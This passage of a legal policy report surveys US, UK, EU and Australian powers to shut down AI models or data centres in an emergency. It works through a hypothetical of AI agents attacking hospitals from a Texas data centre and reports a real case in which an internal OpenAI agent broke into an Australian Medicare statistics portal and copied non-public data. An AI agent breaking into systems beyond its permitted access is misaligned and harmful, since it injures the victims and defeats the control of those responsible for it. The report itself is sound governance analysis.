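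Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine and rejected the government's argument that emergency laws should be exempt from it. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the statute, and three justices dissented. Lower courts therefore have a clear holding on tariffs but no majority view on how to treat other bold uses of emergency powers.

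No president had imposed a tariff under IEEPA in nearly fifty years, and the six justices also took this as strong evidence that the power did not exist. A judge could draw the same inference about power over computers under section 606(c). The government would reply that there were no AI data centres to close until recently, whereas presidents had wanted tariffs throughout IEEPA's existence.

The scale of an order may matter more than its novelty. The tariffs applied to imports from every trading partner, and the government claimed they would reduce deficits by $4 trillion. Tariffs are also a form of tax, and the Constitution reserves the power to tax to Congress. Closing one data centre for a week to stop an attack raises neither problem. An order closing every large AI data centre in the country would be much closer to the tariffs in its economic effects, and at least three justices would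 want clear statutory language from Congress.

### Search warrants

If the customer is American, ordinary criminal procedure gives officials more power than the emergency statutes do. A federal magistrate judge can issue a warrant to search for and seize evidence of a crime or property used to commit one. The FBI must show probable cause, but in urgent cases it can do so by telephone and get a warrant within hours. Agents need no warrant if waiting would put lives at risk, although they would have to defend that judgment later.

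The owner of a data centre does not have to be a suspect for agents to get a warrant to search it. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a police search of a newspaper's offices for photographs of a crime its staff had not committed. Agents with a warrant could force the data centre's door if the owner refused to open it.

A warrant authorises a search or seizure and must describe what agents may take, but it does not order anyone to close a business. In 2011, FBI agents removed racks of servers belonging to the hosting company DigitalOne from a data centre in Virginia, taking unrelated websites offline. A large AI cluster has thousands of connected machines, so removing them would take far too long and could destroy the records on them.

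Agents would do better to disable the rented servers in place, and there is some precedent for a judge approving that. In April 2021 a federal court in Houston let the FBI delete hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned email servers without first asking the owners. But the agents made only a small change to each server and left it running, so a judge might hesitate to let them switch off all of a business's computing.

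A more basic problem is that AI agents cannot commit crimes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking, punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally. If the customer ordered the attack, it committed a crime. If it lost control of its agents, there may be no crime, and without a suspected crime the FBI has no basis for a warrant. The FBI could reasonably suspect a human attacker in the first hours, but that suspicion would be harder to justify once the customer had proved that it did not intend the attack. The FBI could then argue that a customer who learns of the break-ins and leaves the agents running now intends them.

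The owner gets no hearing before agents carry out a warrant. Afterwards, the owner can ask the court to return its property or, if prosecutors charge the owner, to exclude the evidence.

### Forfeiture

Forfeiture transfers ownership to the government and is a poor way to stop an attack. Under the hacking statute, a court can take a convicted person's interest in personal property used for the crime, which includes servers but not land or buildings. The conviction might come years after the attack, though a judge can freeze property earlier to stop the defendant from selling it.

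Prosecutors could take the customer's own equipment and the proceeds of its crimes. They could not take rented servers from an owner who had done nothing wrong, because the customer can forfeit only what it owns. If the owner keeps supplying the servers after the FBI has shown it the evidence, prosecutors might charge it with helping the customer commit the crimes, and it could then forfeit its own machines. They would still have to prove that the owner meant to help, and slowness or stubbornness alone would not be enough.

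### A court injunction

Unlike a warrant, an injunction can order a refusing owner to switch off the agents and keep them off. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order the same day, without hearing from the owner. The order lasts up to 14 days, usually with one extension. The judge then hears both sides and decides whether to continue it. An owner that disobeys is in contempt of court and may face fines that grow every day.

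Under 18 U.S.C. § 1345, the Attorney General can sue to stop certain kinds of fraud, and a separate law allows similar suits over illegal wiretapping. Government lawyers used both laws in April 2011 against Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to steal banking details. A judge in Connecticut let them take over the servers controlling the network and command the infected machines to stop running the malware.

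The fraud provision of § 1345 would cover AI agents that steal money from banks, but it might not cover agents that break into hospitals and take nothing, because the statute does not list hacking as such. The government could instead rely on *In re Debs* (1895), in which the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against a railway strike without requiring a specific statute. The decision still stands, but a modern judge may hesitate to rely on it because of its age and because it concerned mail trains.

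The victims have a clearer right to sue. The hacking law allows anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation to ask for an injunction, subject to some conditions. Microsoft has brought many such cases against the operators of hijacked networks. A hospital could therefore go to court while government lawyers were still looking for grounds, if it could trace the attack to the data centre. It would also have to show that a person had broken the law, so it would face the same problem of intent as the FBI.

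State law may fill part of this gap. A state attorney general can ask a court to stop a public nuisance, meaning an activity that unreasonably interferes with public safety or health, in some circumstances without proving that anyone intended the harm. It is uncertain whether hacking from a data centre would qualify, but that would be easier to argue than that the data centre is a radio beacon.

An order aimed at machines also raises fewer free-speech problems than one aimed at a model. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment does not protect hardware and probably does not protect weights, and that other software is a grey area. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed New York to close a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises, since the state was acting against the prostitution and not the books. A judge could treat the closure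 of a data centre the same way if officials were trying to stop break-ins and not the publication of the model's answers.

### Cutting off the electricity

The Department of Energy can issue emergency orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act if it finds an emergency, such as a shortage of electricity or a sudden rise in demand. These orders can require temporary connections and the generation, delivery or transmission of power, and the department can issue them without notice or a hearing. Wallace, an executive at Everstar, argued in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Energy Emergency Enables Urgent Infrastructure Moves* (2025) that the department should use such orders to connect new reactors and large electricity users more quickly, in order to supply power to AI data centres.

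Section 202(c) is much better suited to keeping electricity flowing than to cutting it off, because everything on its list involves making electricity flow. In a real shortage, the department might direct power to hospitals and leave less for a data centre. Without a shortage, officials would have to argue that the hacking itself was the emergency and that an order about delivery includes an order not to deliver, and both arguments are weak. The owner could ask the department to reconsider and then go to a federal appeals court, but the order would normally stay in force in the meantime.

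Congress created a more suitable power in 2015, in section 215A of the same act. If someone is using electronic means to attack the electricity grid, or is about to, the president can declare a grid security emergency in writing. The Energy Secretary can then order the owners, operators and users of critical parts of the grid to take emergency measures. An order lasts up to 15 days, and the president can extend it. The secretary could plausibly order a utility to disconnect the data centre if the agents in Texas attacked power stations, but he could not do so while they attacked only hospitals and banks.

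Texas has gone further by requiring some large electricity users to have equipment that can cut off their power. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, covers users that draw 75 megawatts or more, and many new AI data centres draw well over that. If these users connect to the grid after the end of 2025, the utility must generally be able to cut their supply when the grid is so short of power that it must disconnect customers. The grid operator gives the order and doesn't need approval from a judge or the governor.

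The equipment would also work during a cyberattack, but the law allows its use only during an electricity shortage. A grid operator that announced a false shortage to stop the agents would be acting unlawfully, and the owner could prove it from the operator's own records. Older data centres may not have the equipment. If Texas legislators wanted a power to stop dangerous computing, extending the existing system to cover it would be easier than building a new one.

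Cutting the electricity supply may not stop the agents immediately. Data centres keep batteries and diesel generators for power cuts, and some have their own gas turbines. An owner who didn't want to shut down could run the servers on those until the fuel ran out.

### When the government must pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Whether it must pay for a data centre depends largely on whether it uses the data centre or only stops the owner from using it.

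Section 606 makes this distinction by requiring compensation for the government's "use or control" of equipment but not for closing it. The president works out the amount and asks Congress for the money. An owner who thinks the amount is too low receives 75 per cent of it and can sue for more. *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, from the Office of Rep. Eshoo, describes a bill that would have required compensation for shutdowns as well.

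The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in two cases arising from the Second World War. The government took over coal mines in 1943 to prevent a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) the Court made it pay for some of a mine's operating losses. In 1942 the government had ordered gold mines to close so that miners would dig for more useful metals. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Court refused compensation because the government had never occupied or used the mines.

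Officials would probably have to pay the owner if they kept the Texas servers running under their own control to trace the agents, but probably not if they switched the servers off for a week. Whether they would have to pay for a long closure is less certain, because courts sometimes treat a severe restriction as a taking that requires compensation, after weighing its cost, the owner's expectations and the purpose of the rule. Officials therefore have a financial reason to close a data centre even when running it under supervision would produce better evidence.

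The rule is harsher for owners when the government seizes property for law enforcement. In *AmeriSource Corp. v. United States* (2008), a federal appeals court refused to compensate an innocent wholesaler whose medicines prosecutors had seized as evidence against someone else and held until they were unsaleable. A cooperating owner whose servers were held as evidence for two years might be in the same position, so its lawyers should ask the FBI to copy the data and return the machines. Courts have also generally refused to treat the blocking of foreign property under IEEPA as a taking.

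An owner entitled to compensation usually has to claim it after the closure, and judges seldom stop a closure because the owner may have a claim.

### Where the powers run out

The hardest case is one in which the customer is American, the data centre's owner refuses to cooperate, and nobody intended the AI agents to attack anyone. IEEPA does not apply without a foreign interest. Section 606(c) probably does not cover servers, and the electricity laws apply only during a shortage or a threat to the grid. Reallocating the chips under the Defense Production Act would be unprecedented. The government could still seek a warrant or an injunction, but for either it may have to show that a person broke the law.

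Mark and Scher suggest an "Emergency Powers Act" may allow the government to restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency, but no federal statute has that name. They also think agencies would need new legislation to require companies to get approval before training or releasing models. An approval requirement would help before an attack but would not by itself authorize anyone to turn off a running server.

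A judge can act within hours and can protect the data centre's other customers, so requiring officials to go to one is not in itself a defect. The law does have a gap in what a judge may order when no one has committed a crime. The table shows how far each power reaches, assuming no war or attack on the grid except where noted.

| Power | American customer, owner cooperates | American customer, owner refuses | Foreign customer, owner wants an order |
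|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's contract rights | Enough to stop the agents | Owner will not use them | Available, but owner will not act alone |
| Section 606(c), devices | Not needed | No clear power over servers | No clear power over servers |
| Section 606(d), wire links | Not needed | Only in war or threat of war | Only in war or threat of war |
| IEEPA | No power | No power | Probably reaches this customer's account and servers, not the whole building |
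| Search warrant | Useful for the customer's data | Yes, if officials suspect a crime; no clear power if nobody intended the attack | Same as for an American customer |
| Forfeiture | Customer's own property, after conviction | Owner's servers only if the owner is convicted | Customer's own property; difficult if the customer stays abroad |
| Injunction sought by the government | Not needed | Yes for fraud or wiretapping; no clear power for other hacking | Same as for an American customer |
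| Injunction sought by victims | Not needed | Yes, if a person broke the hacking law | Yes, if a person broke the hacking law |
| Federal electricity orders | Not needed | No clear power unless the agents threaten the grid | No clear power unless the agents threaten the grid |
| Texas law of 2025 | Not needed | No power without an electricity shortage | No power without an electricity shortage |

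## Existing powers in the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia

American judges and police could act against the data centre in the Texas example. Officials in London, Brussels or Canberra can do less, because most frontier developers keep their staff and servers in the United States. When the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 in June, users in all three places lost access too. A government that wanted to stop a foreign model itself would need a law that applies to companies abroad or to whatever they depend on locally.

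### The British regulators' replies

A 2023 British white paper proposed leaving AI to existing regulators. In February 2024 ministers wrote to thirteen of them, asking each to publish an update on its approach to AI by 30 April. LexBlog's list of recipients includes the Financial Conduct Authority, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The government published the replies on 1 May in *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024). American agencies had responded far less well to their budget office's 2020 template.

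Ministers asked the regulators what steps they were taking, what risks AI posed in their sectors and how their current capability, mainly staff and skills, compared with what they needed. Ministers did not ask for a list of statutory powers, so the replies are a poor guide to which orders a regulator could give an AI developer and how soon.

Ofcom has no direct power to regulate fairness in AI, although fairness was one of the white paper's five principles. Mondaq's *Artificial intelligence UK Regulatory Outlook May 2024* (2024) cites this as an example of an "uneven enforcement patchwork". The Information Commissioner can enforce a duty of fairness under data protection law, but only where personal data is involved, so the same biased system might break the law in one use and not in another.

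Each regulator that received a letter from ministers supervises a sector or a particular kind of harm. None supervises the developers of general-purpose models as such, which is a bigger gap. The science department planned a central team to "analyse and review potential gaps in existing regulatory powers and remits", according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom publishes its strategic approach to AI for 2024/25* (2024). To do that well, the team would have had to ask the regulators about the powers that the letters left out.

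### Emergency regulations

Britain's broadest power is in Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, which lets ministers make temporary law without waiting for Parliament. It covers events or situations that threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment, and war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths, damage to property, and disruption to health services, communications or the supply of money and energy. AI agents shutting down hospitals would meet this description even if nobody intended the attack, so British ministers would avoid the problem of intent that could defeat an American warrant.

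The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen. The new provision must be necessary and urgent, and ministers must be satisfied either that relying on existing legislation would cause serious delay or that it might not work well enough. An inventory of powers would help with this last judgment, because ministers cannot make it properly without knowing what existing law allows.

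The King normally makes the regulations by Order in Council, a formal order issued on ministers' advice. If arranging an Order would cause serious delay, a senior minister, such as the prime minister or a secretary of state, can make the regulations alone. Whoever makes them must declare that the regulations are appropriate, in "due proportion" to the emergency and compatible with the Convention rights protected by the Human Rights Act.

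Emergency regulations can do almost anything that an act of Parliament can. They can prohibit an activity or allow officials to confiscate property, with or without compensation. They cannot introduce conscription, ban strikes or create an offence punishable by more than three months in prison. Ministers must lay the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and the regulations lapse seven days after that unless both Houses approve them. Even if approved, they lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. A court can strike them down for breaching human rights.

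In principle, a minister could issue orders on the same day for British internet providers to block a model and for British data centres to stop running it. Such orders would be harder to justify for a newly released model that testers believe could help people attack hospitals. If no attack had started, a court might doubt that one was "about to occur" merely because it had become easier.

Past practice also suggests that the government would be slow to use Part 2. It did not use these powers even in the COVID-19 pandemic, when it relied on public health law and a new act. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review*, a call for views ahead of a review in 2027, describes the powers as a last resort. The Scottish Government warns planners that nobody can guarantee their use in any given situation. An emergency plan for AI that relied on them alone would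 therefore be risky.

### Control over assets

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets a minister examine deals that may threaten national security. Unlike the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the minister can review buyers of any nationality. The act covers purchases of assets as well as stakes in companies. Assets include land, equipment, and "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value, a definition that covers source code and probably model weights. An asset outside the United Kingdom also counts if someone uses it in connection with activities in the United Kingdom or to supply goods or services to people there.

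The power applies when a person gains control of the asset, for example by acquiring a right to use it or direct its use. The minister can then call in the deal if he reasonably suspects a risk to national security, and can impose an interim order while officials investigate. They have 30 working days, which the minister can extend by 45. At the end he may clear the deal, set conditions or block it. A business that disobeys an order risks a fine of up to £10 million or 5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

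In July 2022 the UK government used the asset power to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. Model weights are similar because they are also know-how that can be licensed. If a British laboratory were about to transfer a dangerous model's weights to a foreign buyer, the minister could probably freeze the transfer within a day.

The act is much less useful against a foreign developer that only sells access to a chatbot. A business subscription arguably gives the customer a right to use an asset, but the minister would have to treat each subscription as an acquisition that itself threatened national security. That would stretch investment law about as far as Lutnick stretched export law when he restricted access to Fable. The minister would also have no deal to review if a developer trained a model and released it without transferring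 anything to anyone.

### Proposals for an AI bill

In its first King's Speech, in July 2024, the Labour government promised to seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models. About 20 months later, Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* complained that there was no bill and no consultation. There was still no bill by September 2026, under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one that month.

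Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would allow regulations to give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or particular AI systems in them, during an AI emergency. The campaign group ControlAI published the text as *Alex Sobel's amendment*. Operators would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises. Computer Weekly reports that the government would give operators as much notice as it could, and that they could challenge a shutdown order in the High Court.

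The government rejected the idea of a kill switch. According to Mondaq's article, such a switch can work only with international agreement. That is largely right for a model running in Virginia, but it does not account for attacks launched from British data centres, which a British minister could stop without anyone else's consent. The amendment would also have allowed a single AI system to be shut down, so other customers could have kept their service.

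In September Sobel also introduced a private member's bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit the development and use of artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition, which covers AI that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" or otherwise defeat human authorities. Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November, but such bills rarely become law and this one had no government backing.

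British ministers prefer voluntary testing. Developers give the government's AI Security Institute early access to their models, and AI minister Kanishka Narayan said binding rules could follow if this no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. The arrangement depends on the US government as well as the companies. The Trump administration had blocked testers outside the United States from seeing frontier models, and the institute only recently resumed testing them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

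Narayan promised in October to amend the cyber security bill to address the risk of losing control of AI systems and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power" and no obligation on developers. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* also quotes her warning that reporting might apply only to operators of essential services, the victims of an attack, and not to AI companies. If so, a British hospital breached by an AI agent would have to report the breach, which it might never notice, but the agent's developer would not.

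### The European Union's powers over models

Of the three, only the European Union has powers that legislators wrote for this purpose. Its AI Act covers any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the provider is based. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains that national authorities enforce most of the act, but only the European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules on these models. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties did.

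The Commission would usually begin by asking for documents. According to the page *Article 91* in its online guide to the act, a request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline. The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. A provider that sends incorrect or misleading information risks a fine.

If the documents are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk specific to the most capable models that could have a significant effect across the Union. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by issuing an alert. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission may appoint outside experts and ask for access to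 the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The evaluators could therefore test the model without relying on the developer's results.

The European Commission's *Article 93* sets out the last stage, in which the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but the paragraph on restriction and withdrawal does not mention an evaluation. The Commission could argue that in an emergency it may request withdrawal without an evaluation if that is "necessary and appropriate". The provider would reply that the strongest measure cannot need less evidence than a milder one, and a court would probably want to see some evidence of the danger.

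Providers have the same right to be heard as companies under the Union's product-safety rules, and normally get at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases, officials can act first and hear the provider afterwards, but they must then review the measure promptly. A provider can offer commitments during the structured dialogue, and the Commission can make these binding instead of restricting the model. Providers can challenge the Commission's decisions before the Union's courts.

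Although the act says "request", a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a foreign developer paid the fine but kept its service running, the Commission would need a way to block the service. It may have that power when the same company makes both the model and the product built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The AI Office then has the powers of a product-safety authority, which can have a website blocked if nothing else will remove a serious risk.

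The act also generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model in California and run it internally without giving the Commission grounds to intervene.

The Commission is not publicly known to have used Article 93 against any model in the article's first four months. It may have sent requests for information that neither side has announced, since the act protects confidential material.

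Europe's best precedent for stopping an AI service quickly comes from an older data protection law. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there within a day or so of the announcement and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. The authority acted over privacy and children's access, and no European regulator has tested whether the same power could be used against a model dangerous for other reasons. But the power belongs in a European inventory because a general-purpose model almost always processes some personal data.

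### Australia's powers during a cyber incident

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 goes further than most laws in letting officials act on a private company's computers. The Home Affairs minister must be satisfied that an incident has affected a critical asset, or is likely to, and that there is a material risk of serious harm to the country's stability, defence or security. No other regulatory system may offer a practical and effective response. The minister can then authorise the head of the Home Affairs department to take one of three measures:

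- demand information from a company;
- direct the company to do something, or to stop doing it, if it is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident itself;
- ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, to intervene, for example by altering software or disconnecting a computer from its network.

The prime minister and the defence minister must also agree to an intervention, which is allowed only after an order to the company has been ruled out as ineffective. An authorisation lasts up to 20 days. The minister normally consults the company first but can skip this if the delay would frustrate the response.

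A direction can be given to a company that is not the victim. If AI agents were attacking an Australian hospital from rented servers in Sydney, the minister could probably have the data centre's owner directed to disconnect the servers. The minister would not have to prove that anyone meant to commit a crime, and this would resolve the hardest version of the Texas example.

The act's coverage of AI itself is less certain. A submission on the *Cyber Security Legislative Package* urged the government to say expressly that critical data storage and processing assets include AI systems, models and related infrastructure. A direction about a data centre is easier to defend than one about a model, because the act plainly covers many data centres.

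The act's powers generally cover only assets in Australia, and the minister may not authorise an offensive cyber operation against whoever is responsible for an incident. The Australian Signals Directorate could disconnect a hospital's server from an AI agent in California, but it could not use the act to break into the developer's network and switch the agent off.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get private data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and copied public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed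 patient records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August. The company told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the event, by emailing an inbox for public tip-offs. Staff first read the email almost 36 hours later, and it took nine days for the prime minister's office and the national cyber officials to hear about it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email.

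Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time, and expressed his "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) began a rapid review the same day. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* covers whether existing offences, penalties and enforcement mechanisms are adequate to deter such incidents, but does not name any power that officials had used or could use against OpenAI.

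The critical-infrastructure act would not have suited this case well, because it generally excludes assets that the national government owns, and by September there was no continuing intrusion to stop. Ministers could also fix their own portal without a statute, but they had no way to make OpenAI tell them sooner.

Services Australia acknowledged in plans from 2022 that it had no legal authority to make other organisations tell it about breaches involving its credentials. The federal auditor later recommended considering a fix, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. A fix might still not have covered the OpenAI incident, because OpenAI found no sign that its agent had taken credentials.

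Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that the inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The Australian Federal Police later told a parliamentary committee that no investigation had begun because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the hack broke no current law. That goes further than the police did, since their reason was procedural and does not settle whether an offence took place. Prosecutors would still struggle to show that a person at OpenAI had intended the access and known that it was unauthorised.

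On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), one recommendation was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a developer that does not take reasonable steps to stop its model causing harm. The offence would let prosecutors focus on the company's precautions instead of its intentions. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations do not themselves create a duty to report incidents. The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

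Albanese suggested that the full report was withheld for national security reasons. Withholding it may protect details of weak systems, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how the reviewers assessed existing law. An earlier exercise, the *AI Legislation Stress Test* of August 2025, was more open about its conclusion. It asked 64 experts about five threats from AI, and most judged current laws inadequate for all five. Greg Sadler, its lead author, said in EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) that no regulator was addressing the risks of general-purpose AI. Expert opinion can show where to look for gaps, but it does not establish which orders an official has the power to issue.

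### Stopping a foreign model within a day

The table compares who could lawfully act within a day in each place if a developer in California released a dangerous model and refused to withdraw it.

| Place | Who could act | What they could stop | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A senior minister, by emergency regulations | Access through British networks, and use of the model in Britain | An emergency must exist or be about to occur |
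| United Kingdom | A minister, under the investment act | A transfer of the weights or of rights over them | Ordinary release involves no deal to review |
| European Union | The Commission, under Article 93 | Supply of the model in the Union | It must justify skipping the hearing, and a refusal leads to a fine |
| European Union | A national data protection authority | Processing of residents' personal data | The danger must involve a breach of data protection law |
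| Australia | The Home Affairs minister, through the department or the Signals Directorate | Computers in Australia, if a serious incident affects critical infrastructure | No general power over a release, or over servers abroad |

The European Commission has the clearest legal power over a release, because it can act before an attack and without a deal to review. British ministers could block a service more directly, but only if they could show an emergency. The Australian minister could act forcefully once an attack had begun, but probably could not stop the release itself.

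The UK, the EU and Australia could not stop the model from running in California without the developer's cooperation or an order from the American government. An agent running there could still reach their hospitals over the internet. A company with large sales in Europe or Britain has a strong commercial reason to cooperate, so a local order may have effects beyond its legal reach. That incentive is absent for an anonymous group that has downloaded the weights.

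How quickly a government can act also depends on how soon it learns of a problem. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected software flaw and now take about ten hours. A minister with the power to act in a day would need to hear from the developer within hours, but Australia heard from OpenAI after 83 days.

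## The White House review of federal powers in 2026

Australia's government reviewed its laws after an AI agent broke into one of the government's websites. In the United States, President Trump had already invited developers in June 2026 to show new models to the government before release. In October he set up a task force to advise on the government's role in AI. Neither step gave officials any new power to issue orders to companies. A bipartisan bill introduced in July would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to order the shutdown of a model.

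### A review that developers may decline

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) 60 days to design a voluntary review with developers. A developer can ask officials whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom officials help to choose. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, not from public release as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports, so the public may wait longer.

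Developers give officials access to the model, under rules on confidentiality and intellectual property. The order does not call for the reports on training and safety tests that President Biden had required. It also does not specify whether officials get the weights or can only use a running model.

The director of the NSA decides which models the review covers, using a classified test of how well a model can attack computer systems. A model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the review.

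Trump cited no particular statute, only his general authority under the Constitution and the laws. He didn't need a specific one, because companies can refuse officials' requests for access. Ball and Frazier had recommended a voluntary review a month earlier. They argued that developers would probably agree to one, because a company that skipped the tests would be blamed for any attacks that followed, and because cooperation might prevent a compulsory scheme. They wanted CAISI to run the tests, but Trump's order gives CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, only a consulting role.

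Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers do not take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It adds that a central store of sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

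### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

The government asked OpenAI to delay a model before the review formally existed. On 26 June, five weeks before the framework was due, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities, and had limited the launch at their request. OpenAI's Sam Altman called this "bad news", since the company had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

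OpenAI's statement mentioned no law behind the request. But the order against Anthropic was two weeks old, and the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on the same day as OpenAI's limited launch. The two companies ended up in much the same position, OpenAI by agreement and Anthropic under an order. OpenAI very likely had Anthropic's case in mind when it considered its own.

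### Whether this is licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration now runs a licensing system without a statute, because it decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The Center also calls the order against Anthropic a "stark contradiction" of section 3(c). That claim goes too far, because section 3(c) limits only what section 3 itself authorises, and section 5 preserves every power that Congress has given to an agency. Commerce relied on export law, so its letter was consistent with the executive order, even if developers had expected gentler treatment.

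The newsletter writer hightechir explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* how the review could become compulsory without any threat. The test is classified, so a developer must take part to learn whether its model is covered. Officials also help select the partners who get early access, which makes participation commercially valuable. hightechir also allows that developers may instead ignore the framework because nothing forces them to use it.

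Critics who want binding rules worry more about that second outcome. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, who co-chairs the Congressional AI Caucus, criticised the order for still letting companies release powerful models as they choose. The centrist think tank Third Way says in *Check Before Launch* that a developer can withdraw at any time, and that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for reliable testing. It wants a mandatory review that can stop a release.

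The complaints that the review is too coercive and that it is too weak can both be right, because they apply to different developers. A company that serves its model from its own computers has seen what an export-control letter can do and will probably treat a request as an instruction, while one that publishes its weights has less to fear from export law.

Secrecy makes the arrangement harder to judge. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. According to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, only the companies taking part would see the details, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.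 (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are one critic's view.)

The hacking tests are kept secret for a good reason, since publishing them would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. That reason does not justify keeping the procedure secret. Developers outside the group cannot find out who makes the decision, how long it may take or how to contest it. The Center for American Progress gives the example of officials secretly approving one political party as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other. Nobody has reported this happening, but outsiders could not check whether it had.

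Under a licensing statute, a rejected applicant could normally challenge the decision in court. OpenAI instead agreed to a request, so it had almost nothing to appeal.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force on 4 October, the week after he met the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The task force's name follows an executive order of 29 September that told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most of their documents. The order does not change the wording of statutes, so anyone searching federal records for powers over AI must now use both terms.

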